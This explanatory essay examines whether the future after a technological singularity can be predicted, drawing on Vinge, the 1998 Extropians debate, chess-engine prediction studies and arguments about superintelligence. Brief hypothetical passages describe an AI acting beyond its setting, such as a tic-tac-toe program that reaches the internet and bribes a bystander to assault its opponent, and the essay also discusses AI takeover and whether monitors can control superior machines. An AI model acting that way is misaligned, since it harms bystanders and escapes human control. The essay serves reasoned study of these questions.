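# The technological singularity: can we reason about a civilisation more intelligent than ourselves?

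## What the singularity is said to be, and which claim is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than humans. These minds might be computers, networks of computers and their users, or people with improved brains. Many writers also claim that nobody living before that point can know what the world will be like after it. The two claims are separate, since someone can expect such minds within a few decades and still think that we can say a good deal about what follows.

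The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* explains, it means a point at which an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The equations that describe a black hole do this at its centre. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict both break down there. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied the metaphor to human history. In stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986, the rest of humanity disappears while a few characters are sealed inside devices that cut them off from time, and the survivors have to work out what happened.

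### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word had already appeared in this sense in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. The remark also leaves open whether anyone could foresee what would follow, since human affairs could change past recognition in a way that somebody had predicted.

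In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good added greater-than-human intelligence to the idea of a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000. Vinge objected that Good had foreseen the runaway improvement but missed its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

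Vinge had talked about the singularity since the 1980s, but the text that everyone cites is a talk he gave in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. In the abstract, Vinge announces that within thirty years we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
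- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that we could reasonably count the user as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and Vinge was confident about the date because hardware had been improving steadily. He also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress could stall, leaving a golden age that was rich but stagnant.

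Vinge never numbered the steps that took him from smarter minds to an unknowable future, but one can reconstruct them:

1. Technology creates minds more intelligent than ours.
2. Those minds take over the work of progress and do it faster. Animals solve new problems little faster than natural selection does. Humans try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than that. The new minds would run such trials faster still.
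3. One thing they would make progress on is the making of minds, so still more intelligent ones follow, at shorter intervals.
4. The later minds differ from us in kind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would not arrive at any human insight, he suggested, and we might stand to a strongly superhuman mind as the dog stands to us.
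5. Our expectations about the future rest on a history that human-level minds made. With different minds in charge, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Most of this is about speed, and speed alone doesn't make anything unknowable. A falling rock accelerates, and we can still predict where it will land. The unknowability has to come from the difference in kind. Vinge offered analogies for that difference (the dog, the rise of humankind among the animals) and reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". But he evidently didn't believe that nothing could be known about a posthuman world. The same essay argues that such a world would still have niches for minds of roughly human ability, and that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably consist of many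 cooperating parts, some of them very competent in their own right. It also says that our best guesses about that world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

### The debate of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson tried to define the idea more precisely. He complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined it critically. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did: Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They included novelists, philosophers, programmers and a quantum physicist. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge answered each comment, and the argument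 continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match humans. This group mostly did not press that objection and instead disputed his claim of unknowability. On 16 September he restated his position in a post included in the selected messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He argued that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continues for some years more, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

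"Less understandable than before" is a fairly modest comparison that leaves room for understanding quite a lot. Hanson answered within the hour and was disappointed. It now seemed to him that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come when we get superhumans. In the post Hanson was answering, Vinge treated the singularity as one scenario among several. He gave the highest odds to a very sudden takeoff through finely distributed computing, and the next highest to there being no singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

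In his written replies to the commentators, Vinge separated a "mild form", on which a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable, from a "strong version", on which superhumans would be unknowable to us. He thought the mild form very credible and still leaned towards the strong one, though he called this an intuition. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could grasp higher levels in at least a general way, and said that he had found such level-headed views more and more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He also did not see the change as just more of the usual progress. Three days after the restatement, he explained why he preferred "singularity" to the gentler "horizon". A horizon recedes as the same traveller walks towards it, but the coming change might be more like a four-cell embryo becoming a child,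 and he thought it a stretch to say that the embryo had merely moved along to better things.

### Several claims under one word

Some of the quarrel was about words, and two of the participants did most to sort it out. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, observed in his comment *Singularity and Predictability* that people used "the singularity" for at least three distinct things:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
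- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. (In its usual wider sense, a superintelligence is any mind, or organised group of minds, that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field.)
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three, but couldn't tell which of them were part of the definition. If fast progress and superhuman minds both arrive and forecasting still works, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. The choice is only about what the word means, but people who choose differently will misunderstand each other.

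Each of the three can hold without the others. Von Neumann's remark describes something like Verticality, brought about by ordinary human minds. Vinge used the term "soft takeoff" for Superintelligence without Verticality, in which the new minds arrive and the world changes gradually. He thought this much safer and hoped for it. Unpredictability requires neither Superintelligence nor Verticality. In a later survey of singularity models, Sandberg describes a simple market model in which nobody is more intelligent than anybody else, and supply and demand take turns to set price and quantity. With some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic. Even the smallest uncertainty about today's state then grows exponentially, and forecasts beyond a certain date are guesses.

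Bostrom thought the first two claims might both be true and the third false. He objected to making Unpredictability part of the definition because it "tends to create a mental block". He also pointed out that it is a strong claim, since it holds both that we know little about the world after the singularity and that we cannot know much about it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way rather than a bad one, because they couldn't tell which present actions lead to which outcomes. That unwelcome consequence doesn't make the thesis false, but it is a lot to accept on the basis of an analogy with dogs. Bostrom also thought he could already make some predictions, such as that the new minds would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

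Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, had distinguished three versions of the singularity, which Broderick passed on in his comment. In the Transcension, we become, or give way to, something "completely different and unknowable". The Inflexion Point is the moment when the long S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things get too weird.

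Each of these can also hold without the others. Progress can pass its inflexion point with no new kind of mind in sight, and a world where progress is levelling off should if anything be easier to forecast. A Prediction Horizon is a limit on the forecaster, and we would face one if events merely became too fast and complicated to follow. Broderick noted that it does not imply the space-time engineering and new universes that people often associate with the Transcension. The Transcension's label already contains the word "unknowable", but people might turn into something radically different in ways that an observer could partly foresee. Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of the three versions, because discussions of it tend to stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as a believer's might stop at the will of God.

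By the time Sandberg wrote that survey, his list of meanings had grown to nine. One was progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he said few if any people find plausible. Vinge conceded to McCluskey that the worst thing about the word "singularity" is its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He used the metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and we need a more complicated description. Models often fail in science, and scientists usually respond by building better ones.

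Writers still disagree about whether unpredictability belongs in the definition. The philosopher David Thorstad leaves it out and defines a singularity as a deep break in human history, after which our fate depends mostly on our relations with artificial agents. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes "inherent unpredictability", which raises the question of how anyone could urge action on something unpredictable. It answers with the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a randomly timed trigger. Nobody can say when the bomb will go off, but it would be odd to conclude that we know nothing about the situation.

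### What counts as a prediction

Whether the unpredictability thesis is true depends on what counts as predicting, and it was the quantum physicist Nielsen who defined the term. A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain. Most predictions concern less certain events, and predicting one of these means using evidence to assign unequal probabilities to the possible futures. His example was the 1996 American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. Nobody could be certain of the winner beforehand, but the evidence justified a very high probability for Clinton, so the election was far from unpredictable.

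By this standard, Unpredictability is an extreme claim, because we would have to regard every physically possible future as equally likely. It is hard even to state such a view consistently. If "humans survive" and "humans die out" each get a probability of one half, then splitting extinction into five kinds and treating all six outcomes as equally likely lowers the probability of survival to one sixth, though nobody has learned anything. The standard also makes the opposing view very easy to satisfy, since a forecaster who moves from 50 per cent to 51 has made a prediction in Nielsen's sense, though a useless one. Whether prediction is possible at all therefore matters much less than which features of a superhuman world we can give lopsided odds on, and how lopsided those odds are.

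Nielsen also remarked in passing that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable. The chaotic market is an example, since its rules are simple but its future is hard to predict. It is also possible to predict something without understanding it. In the email discussion, Hal Finney, a programmer, took up the comparison of humans with insects and asked what an insect's built-in model of the world gets right about us. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies, so its model works within the narrow range of things that matter to it.

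"Unknowable" therefore covers at least four questions: what a superior mind will do, what will result, whether we could understand its explanation, and what it would be like to live in the world it makes. A woman blind from birth who is about to have an eye operation can't say what the surgeon will do next, but she can be fairly confident of the result if the surgeon has a good record. She could learn the optics and anatomy if someone taught her. She won't know what seeing is like until the bandages come off, but her almost complete ignorance of that doesn't reduce her confidence in the result.

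Bostrom made the same distinction. He allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, in the sense that we might have no feeling for what their lives are like, but he saw no reason why that should stop us from usefully predicting much of what they do. The distinction also matters for Vinge's evidence, which came from novelists. A novelist has to show from the inside how people live, and a forecaster needs much less than that. Sullivan wrote on the email list that if human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, no science fiction writer could tell a story about it, but an economist watching the same events might record only a modest rise in gross national product.

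## Predicting a smarter agent: its moves and its results

The blind patient cannot predict what her surgeon will do next. According to one argument, she never could unless she became as good a surgeon herself, however long she studied him. Writers on the singularity usually make this argument about chess, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

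### The strict argument

Suppose a spectator claims that she can always name Deep Blue's next move in advance. The argument against her goes like this:

1. In every position, she can name the exact move that Deep Blue would make.
2. She is free to make that move herself.
3. Skill at chess is just skill at choosing moves, so anyone who always makes Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. She therefore plays as well as Deep Blue.
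5. But Deep Blue plays better than she does.

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's move could play chess as well as it does, so a weaker player must be unable to predict its move in some positions. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia largely about advanced AI, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the reasoning to superintelligence in general. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which by definition no person is.

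The chess version is valid, but it shows only that the spectator can't name the move in every position. She may still be able to name it in most. If an opponent has just captured Deep Blue's queen and there is one obvious way to capture back, a beginner knows what comes next. Deep Blue can also be the better player without judging every position better than she does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, misjudges. White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything, and a person sees at once that the game is a draw. Stockfish, which relies on deep search, rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game.

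The argument is also about exact moves. A spectator who gives one of Deep Blue's possible moves a 60 per cent chance and another a 30 per cent chance has made a prediction in Nielsen's sense, even though she hasn't named the exact move. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

The spectator must also work unaided, because someone with a second, identical machine could predict Deep Blue's move by letting that machine choose one. Arbital therefore limits the principle to prediction "without machine aid". A reader of the entry objected that a person could also run the program by hand, on paper, so Deep Blue is faster than we are but not really better. A person could do this in principle, but with enough paper and enough lifetimes they could also *play* as well as Deep Blue, so the argument survives. It concerns what the spectator and Deep Blue can do in the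 time a game allows, and leaves open how much people could predict with strong machines of their own.

If you could predict a stronger chess player's every move, you could play as well as they do, because chess players share a board, a set of legal moves and an aim. Outside chess, predicting an agent doesn't always let you match its skill. A shopkeeper who correctly foresaw everything the central bank would do still couldn't set interest rates, and someone who knows that a brilliant physicist takes the 8.15 train every morning can predict that decision without learning any physics. To copy an agent's skill, you have to know what it would do in your situation and with your aims, rather than what it will do in its own. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't address this distinction. It shows that nobody could foresee all of a superintelligence's decisions, including its answers to every problem we might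 set it, but it doesn't rule out foreseeing particular ones.

### A rule about fictional characters

The principle began as advice to novelists. Vinge once tried to write a story much like the one he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. Yudkowsky later restated the lesson as a law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would really think.

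Yudkowsky lists some ways authors can cheat a little when writing characters smarter than themselves. An author can plant a useful object early in the story for the hero to need later, or choose only puzzles that the hero can solve. She can also declare that a clever-sounding plan works, though many such plans fail in real life. The novelist Larry Niven noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This helps much more with a mind that is merely fast (Vinge's "weak superhumanity") than with one that thinks better thoughts. But an author can still write that the heroine wins, since the author needs the heroine's intelligence only to work out how.

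### How often anyone guesses the move

Researchers have measured how often one player, usually a computer program, correctly guesses another's next move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to choose chess moves without the usual search, then counted how often a network picked the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked best. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports that their most accurate network, trained on 15 billion data points, did so in 63.5 per cent of test positions. That network plays at grandmaster level against people online, yet it misses Stockfish's preferred move more than a third of the time.

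If each guess independently has a 63.5 per cent chance of being right, the chance of guessing ten consecutive moves in a game correctly is about 1 per cent, and for forty moves it is below one in fifty million.

Networks that are better at predicting a stronger player's moves tend to play better themselves, as the strict argument implies, but the connection is loose. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports how often chess networks matched the move chosen by the engine Stockfish, along with their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A network that matched Stockfish in 22 per cent of positions was rated 1,075, and one that matched it in 40 per cent was rated 1,521, but another that matched it in 29 per cent was rated only 1,078. The match rate gives an obvious recapture the same weight as a decisive sacrifice, and it treats all misses alike, whether the network chose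 an equally good move or a blunder.

Surprisingly, very strong chess programs are not the best at predicting weaker players' moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how well programs predict the moves of amateurs. Stockfish and Leela, both very strong, never predicted more than 46 per cent of moves correctly at any skill level. Maia, a family of networks trained on amateurs' games, predicted between 46 and just over 52 per cent. Adding a search through future moves, which accounts for much of such programs' strength, tended to make the predictions worse.

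Being far better than someone is evidently not enough to predict what he will do. Weak players make mistakes that a strong player wouldn't think of, and many positions offer several reasonable moves. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that we should expect surprise in proportion to the gap in intelligence, seems too simple given these figures. They also weaken the case for treating the unpredictability of a superior mind as special. If the best chess programs can't predict half the moves of a club player, our failure to predict a superintelligence's moves would be rather weak evidence of how far above us it was.

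### Confidence in the result

The spectator can still reasonably bet on Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves. Her state of mind is called "Vingean uncertainty", which means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what it will bring about. As she becomes more convinced of Deep Blue's strength, she becomes less confident about its next move and more confident that it will win.

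The Elo system puts numbers on that confidence. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a lead of 400, the exponent is −1, the denominator is 1.1 and the expected score is about 0.91. Each further 400 points divides the second term of the denominator by ten.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score of the stronger player |
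|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

(An expected score of 0.91 is not quite a 91 per cent chance of winning. A player who wins 82 games in a hundred and draws the other 18 also scores 0.91.)

The network that matched Stockfish's move in 40 per cent of positions was rated 1,168 points below Stockfish, which had a rating of 2,689 in the same set of results. By the formula, Stockfish's expected score against the network is about 0.999. The third decimal place is unreliable at such a large gap, but anyone can still predict that Stockfish will win, even though the network usually fails to predict its next move.

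A chess spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without knowing which moves it will make, even though the result follows from the moves and the rules. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns she writes down odds for every legal move, and that a second machine, when playing from the same position, picks a move at random according to those odds. At any single turn she expects the same of both machines, but over a whole game she expects Deep Blue to win and the random machine to make a losing mistake sooner or later. If Deep Blue makes a move to which she gave 2 per cent, she concludes that the move is better than she thought, whereas if the random machine makes it, she concludes that the move is as bad as it looks and was picked by chance.

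So her beliefs about the result contain information that her beliefs about the individual moves don't. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every line of play, but no mind can work them all out. A stronger player knows more of these consequences than you do, so a strange move from that player is evidence that you missed one.

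### What you have to know first

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives an example without an opponent. A friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident it will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had started from another part of town. An astronomer predicting a planet's position has to start from where it is now and calculate forwards. The passenger doesn't need the starting point or the route, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

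To predict a result this way, we need to know the agent's goal and the rules it acts under, and the agent must have a large advantage over whatever stands in its way. Chess meets all three conditions, which makes it an unusually favourable example.

Take away the known goal and very little remains. If the friend has secretly decided to take his passenger to a surprise party, good driving makes the arrival at the airport *less* likely. In general, the statement that a superior agent will get what it wants says nothing about the world until someone fills in what it wants. (Which goals such an agent would probably have, or would adopt as means to other ends, is a separate question.)

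Intelligence is only one of the things that decide a contest, so being cleverer than everybody else doesn't guarantee that an agent can overcome the obstacles it actually faces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than a day and became far stronger than any human. The post puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo points, a thousand above a typical grandmaster, but estimates that it would play at only about 1,500 if it started without its queen, which would make the grandmaster the heavy favourite. That estimate is calculated from the value of the pieces rather than taken from a match, and a program that had practised playing without a queen might do better.

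Extra intelligence may also help little in some arenas. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Lawrence, who argues that the complexity of the environment limits how useful intelligence can be, because uncertainty accumulates so quickly as one looks ahead. But a reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI notes that fairly simple control systems can hold the hot plasma in a fusion reactor in place because they react fast, even though the plasma is extremely chaotic. An agent that can keep correcting can therefore bring about a result it couldn't have forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the gain from genius varies with the question. Someone who really understood AI and economics might make much better predictions than the rest of us about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. To predict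 whether the smarter party will win, an observer therefore also has to know something about the contest.

### When the arena is rich

A passenger knows what kinds of thing can happen to a car in a city. But in a domain that Arbital's writers call "rich", nobody can list the possible strategies or set limits to them in advance. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as an example, because what we know about it doesn't let us put absolute limits on what someone could achieve. It also gives a practical test, which is whether people keep discovering better strategies. By that test chess is rich too, even though its rules are short.

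Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, because a child can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could then at best draw against her. A problem can also be hard without being rich. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes one with a single excellent solution among a vast number of worthless ones, and no clues to where it is. A much smarter agent might do no better there than a person, because extra thought wouldn't help it find the solution.

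In a rich domain an agent may be "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that people can't survey the options it chooses from. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* separates a weak kind from a strong one. In the weak kind, the agent does something we hadn't thought of but would have recognised as a good idea. In the strong kind, the agent knows facts we don't, and we wouldn't see that its plan would work even if it showed us. Someone in the eleventh century would understand a proposal to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but a drawing of an air conditioner would give him no reason to think the device cooled anything. An agent needn't be smarter than us to surprise us in the weak way, since even a rather stupid program may search among options that people find hard to imagine.

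One argument that a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable is historical. People in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits of what people in the twentieth would do, although they belonged to the same species, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the rules that matter. Arbital also counts human psychology as a rich domain, with weaknesses that nobody knew about until someone exploited them. The opposing argument is that some rules are very well tested. Yampolskiy repeats the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

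The Forum post that discusses AlphaZero is mostly reassuring. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries, and experts can give reasons for and against most of its moves. According to the post, a superintelligence asked to make paperclips would give familiar advice about good equipment, cheap metal and sensible locations. A reader replied that go looks different, and that we should extrapolate from tic-tac-toe, where we can match the best machine, through chess to go and beyond, as the range of strategies widens. The objection is fair, though three games are little evidence of a trend. Chess shows that a superior player needn't be alien to us, but we can't infer from it what happens in an arena with rules that we haven't discovered.

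Every restricted setting, such as a board game, is part of the real world, so an agent in it may have options that the rules don't cover. In an example from Arbital, a tic-tac-toe program switches its transistors so that they work as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The program is still trying to win at tic-tac-toe, but an observer who had worked out its every possible move on the board would have predicted a draw.

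In the real world, the result is also harder to separate from the moves. In chess, only who wins matters. The airport passenger also cares whether his friend runs over a cyclist on the way, and his confidence about the destination doesn't cover that. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them have harmful side effects. A forecast based on an agent's goal covers only what the goal specifies, while people who ask about life after the singularity mostly want to know about everything else.

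### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares build their book on the difference between predicting a path and predicting where it leads. The opening chapter is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". A hard call is a detail that nobody could work out beforehand, while an easy call is an outcome that one can foresee without the details. In their supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, they use the chess engine Stockfish 17 as an example, with its moves as the hard call and its victory as the easy one. They then extend the pattern to machines that steer the real world. In their view, greater intelligence makes such a machine's individual actions harder to foresee, but it should make us more confident that the machine will arrive at "whatever destination" it was aiming for.

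This describes Vingean uncertainty correctly, but the word "whatever" leaves the goal unspecified, and the easy call that gives the book its title depends on what the goal is. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven because it depends on three questions left unsettled in the book: how hard it is to give an AI the goals we intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These correspond quite closely to what makes the chess call easy. We know what Stockfish is trying to do and that it is strong enough to do it, and nothing that happens before the game is likely to change either.

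Other critics object to the reasoning itself. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains of "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Anyone can test the Stockfish example by playing the program, but extending it from a chessboard to the world is much closer to a thought experiment. The blog Bayesian Investor says the authors still seem to think of an AI's values as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Such a rule would give an AI a definite goal. If the AI had a loose bundle of habits and conflicting wishes instead, it might not have one, and knowing that it is clever would then tell us less about the outcome.

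### If the actions are unpredictable, are the results too?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a competition on AI risk, reject the usual way of separating predictions of an agent's actions from predictions of their results. They grant that nobody needs to foresee a machine's every output. But calling it safe requires predicting whether its behaviour will tend to have acceptable outcomes, and they think that appealing to its goals assumes the answer.

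Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three things that a system's "goal" might mean. First, it might be a summary of what the system tends to do, just as "rabbits want carrots" might mean only that rabbits tend to eat them. In that case, nobody can know the goal without already knowing the behaviour. Second, it might be something the system picked up in training. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may really have learned to like red ground, and may colour the floor if given paint. Third, it might be a rule that engineers wired in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing such a rule would solve the problem, but they regard it as a technological fantasy for the sort of system people actually train.

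The charge of circularity seems too strong. We know from Kasparov's past behaviour that he wants to win, and we use that to predict games he hasn't played yet, which is ordinary induction. The robot with the paint is a better objection. It behaved perfectly until it had an option that it never had in the maze. A superior agent in a rich domain would keep finding new options, and its past behaviour is weaker evidence of its goal in those new situations, where we most need to know the goal.

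They also argue more generally that no fairly simple method can predict with certainty whether a very intelligent machine would do harm. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it can only find out what its reasons support by weighing them. If people had such a method, the machine could use it on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

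The argument depends on the words "with certainty", as its authors concede. People often predict their own choices with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream with dinner. The argument therefore counts against *provably* safe machines but does not apply to forecasts that give odds. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when the stakes are this high, odds are not enough unless they come with a guaranteed margin of error. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must share that system's structure. A monitor able to control a superior machine would then be about as complicated as the machine and about as hard to predict.

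But that theorem is about control. The chess spectator wins her bets without a mental model of how Deep Blue works, because she only has to pick the winner. She would need to know much more about the machine to make it lose.

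## Whether human minds could understand what a superior mind knows

The chess spectator can predict that the machine will win without understanding any of its moves. Suppose that after the game the machine explains them honestly, at whatever length she needs. Following a good idea is usually much easier than finding it, so she might understand a move that she could never have guessed. Vinge was inclined to think that even an explanation like this would fail if it came from a strongly superhuman mind, and he often argued for this view by comparing humans with animals.

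### Goldfish, insects and chimpanzees

In the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, Vinge guessed that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish. The human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technical changes, but he expected this one to be a greater kind of change. No teacher could get a goldfish to understand a mortgage, and if the gap between a superior mind and ours is as large, patient teaching would not help us understand what it knows.

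Finney used the example of a butterfly, which gets by on a crude model of large animals, in his reply to a similar analogy with insects. He pointed out that insects probably have no understanding at all, so they can't be an example of limited understanding. But they do have a built-in model of the world, which often helps them cope very well with people. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside us, frequently to our detriment. Finney concluded that we might be able to infer some simple things about posthumans even if their mental life were far beyond our imagination.

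This reply supports the possibility of some prediction, but not of comprehension. It also relies on animals whose instincts happened to suit life among humans. The dodo also had a built-in model of large animals, but that model didn't account for hunters.

Hanson attacked the analogy more directly. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas humans have a general language and can reason about things they have never encountered, including minds unlike their own. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which each creature baffles those well below it. In his view, whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. He added that even rather stupid computer programs can understand most things if someone explains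 them in enough detail.

I think Hanson's reply works against the comparison with goldfish but not the one with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees learn from one another and use simple tools, so they presumably have some capacity for abstraction, yet nobody can teach one algebra. If abstraction comes in degrees, we may have a great deal of it but still less than is possible.

The analogy still leaves it possible that a mind can't detect the limits of its own understanding. Hanson allowed that the best understanding of the most competitive new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed. But he saw little reason to think that no one could explain these concepts to us, and he cited how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. That example shows that people can learn very strange ideas. But people also invented quantum computers, so it is little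 evidence about ideas that no human could have come up with.

### The universality argument

A more ambitious argument for human understanding starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing tried to describe what a person does when calculating. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the passage where Turing starts with the squared paper of a child's arithmetic book, then observes that one long strip of squares would work just as well. A Turing machine works on such a strip, called a tape. At each step it reads the symbol in one square and looks up a rule in a finite table, which determines what to write there, which way to move and which part of the table to use next.

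A *universal* Turing machine has a table that lets it read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate that machine step by step. One machine with one fixed set of rules can therefore do the work of all the others, if it has enough time and tape. The argument from this to human understanding has six steps:

1. A universal Turing machine with enough time and tape can carry out any computation.
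2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a universal machine's rules.
3. Whatever a superior mind does when it thinks is computation.
4. So a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking.
5. Understanding something consists in carrying out the right computation.
6. So a person with enough time and paper could understand anything that a superior mind understands.

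Sullivan made a version of this argument in his 1998 comment, replying to Yudkowsky's suggestion that some beings might think on a level we couldn't perceive. He imagined a being that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because they are built into its brain, much as a number line may be built into ours. Dogs probably have a number line too, he wrote, but they can't get beyond it, whereas people worked out the theory of infinite numbers without any instinct for them. A being born with that instinct would have a head start on us, but it wouldn't know anything we couldn't learn. Since many people can act as universal Turing machines, Sullivan found it hard to see how there could be a problem in the universe that we couldn't comprehend, apart from why anything exists at all. He compared the gap between us and faster or larger minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory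 and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he had seen no reason to believe that a superior mind would differ from ours in that way.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a similar conclusion in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, and thinks an artificial intelligence would be another universal explainer, not different in kind from us. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than a belief in the supernatural.

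The second half of the dilemma doesn't follow, because someone can hold that everything in the world is natural and has an explanation, and also that some explanations are beyond a particular species. Thunder has a natural explanation even though dogs can't understand it. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, but that assumes the claim he set out to defend.

### Running a program and understanding it

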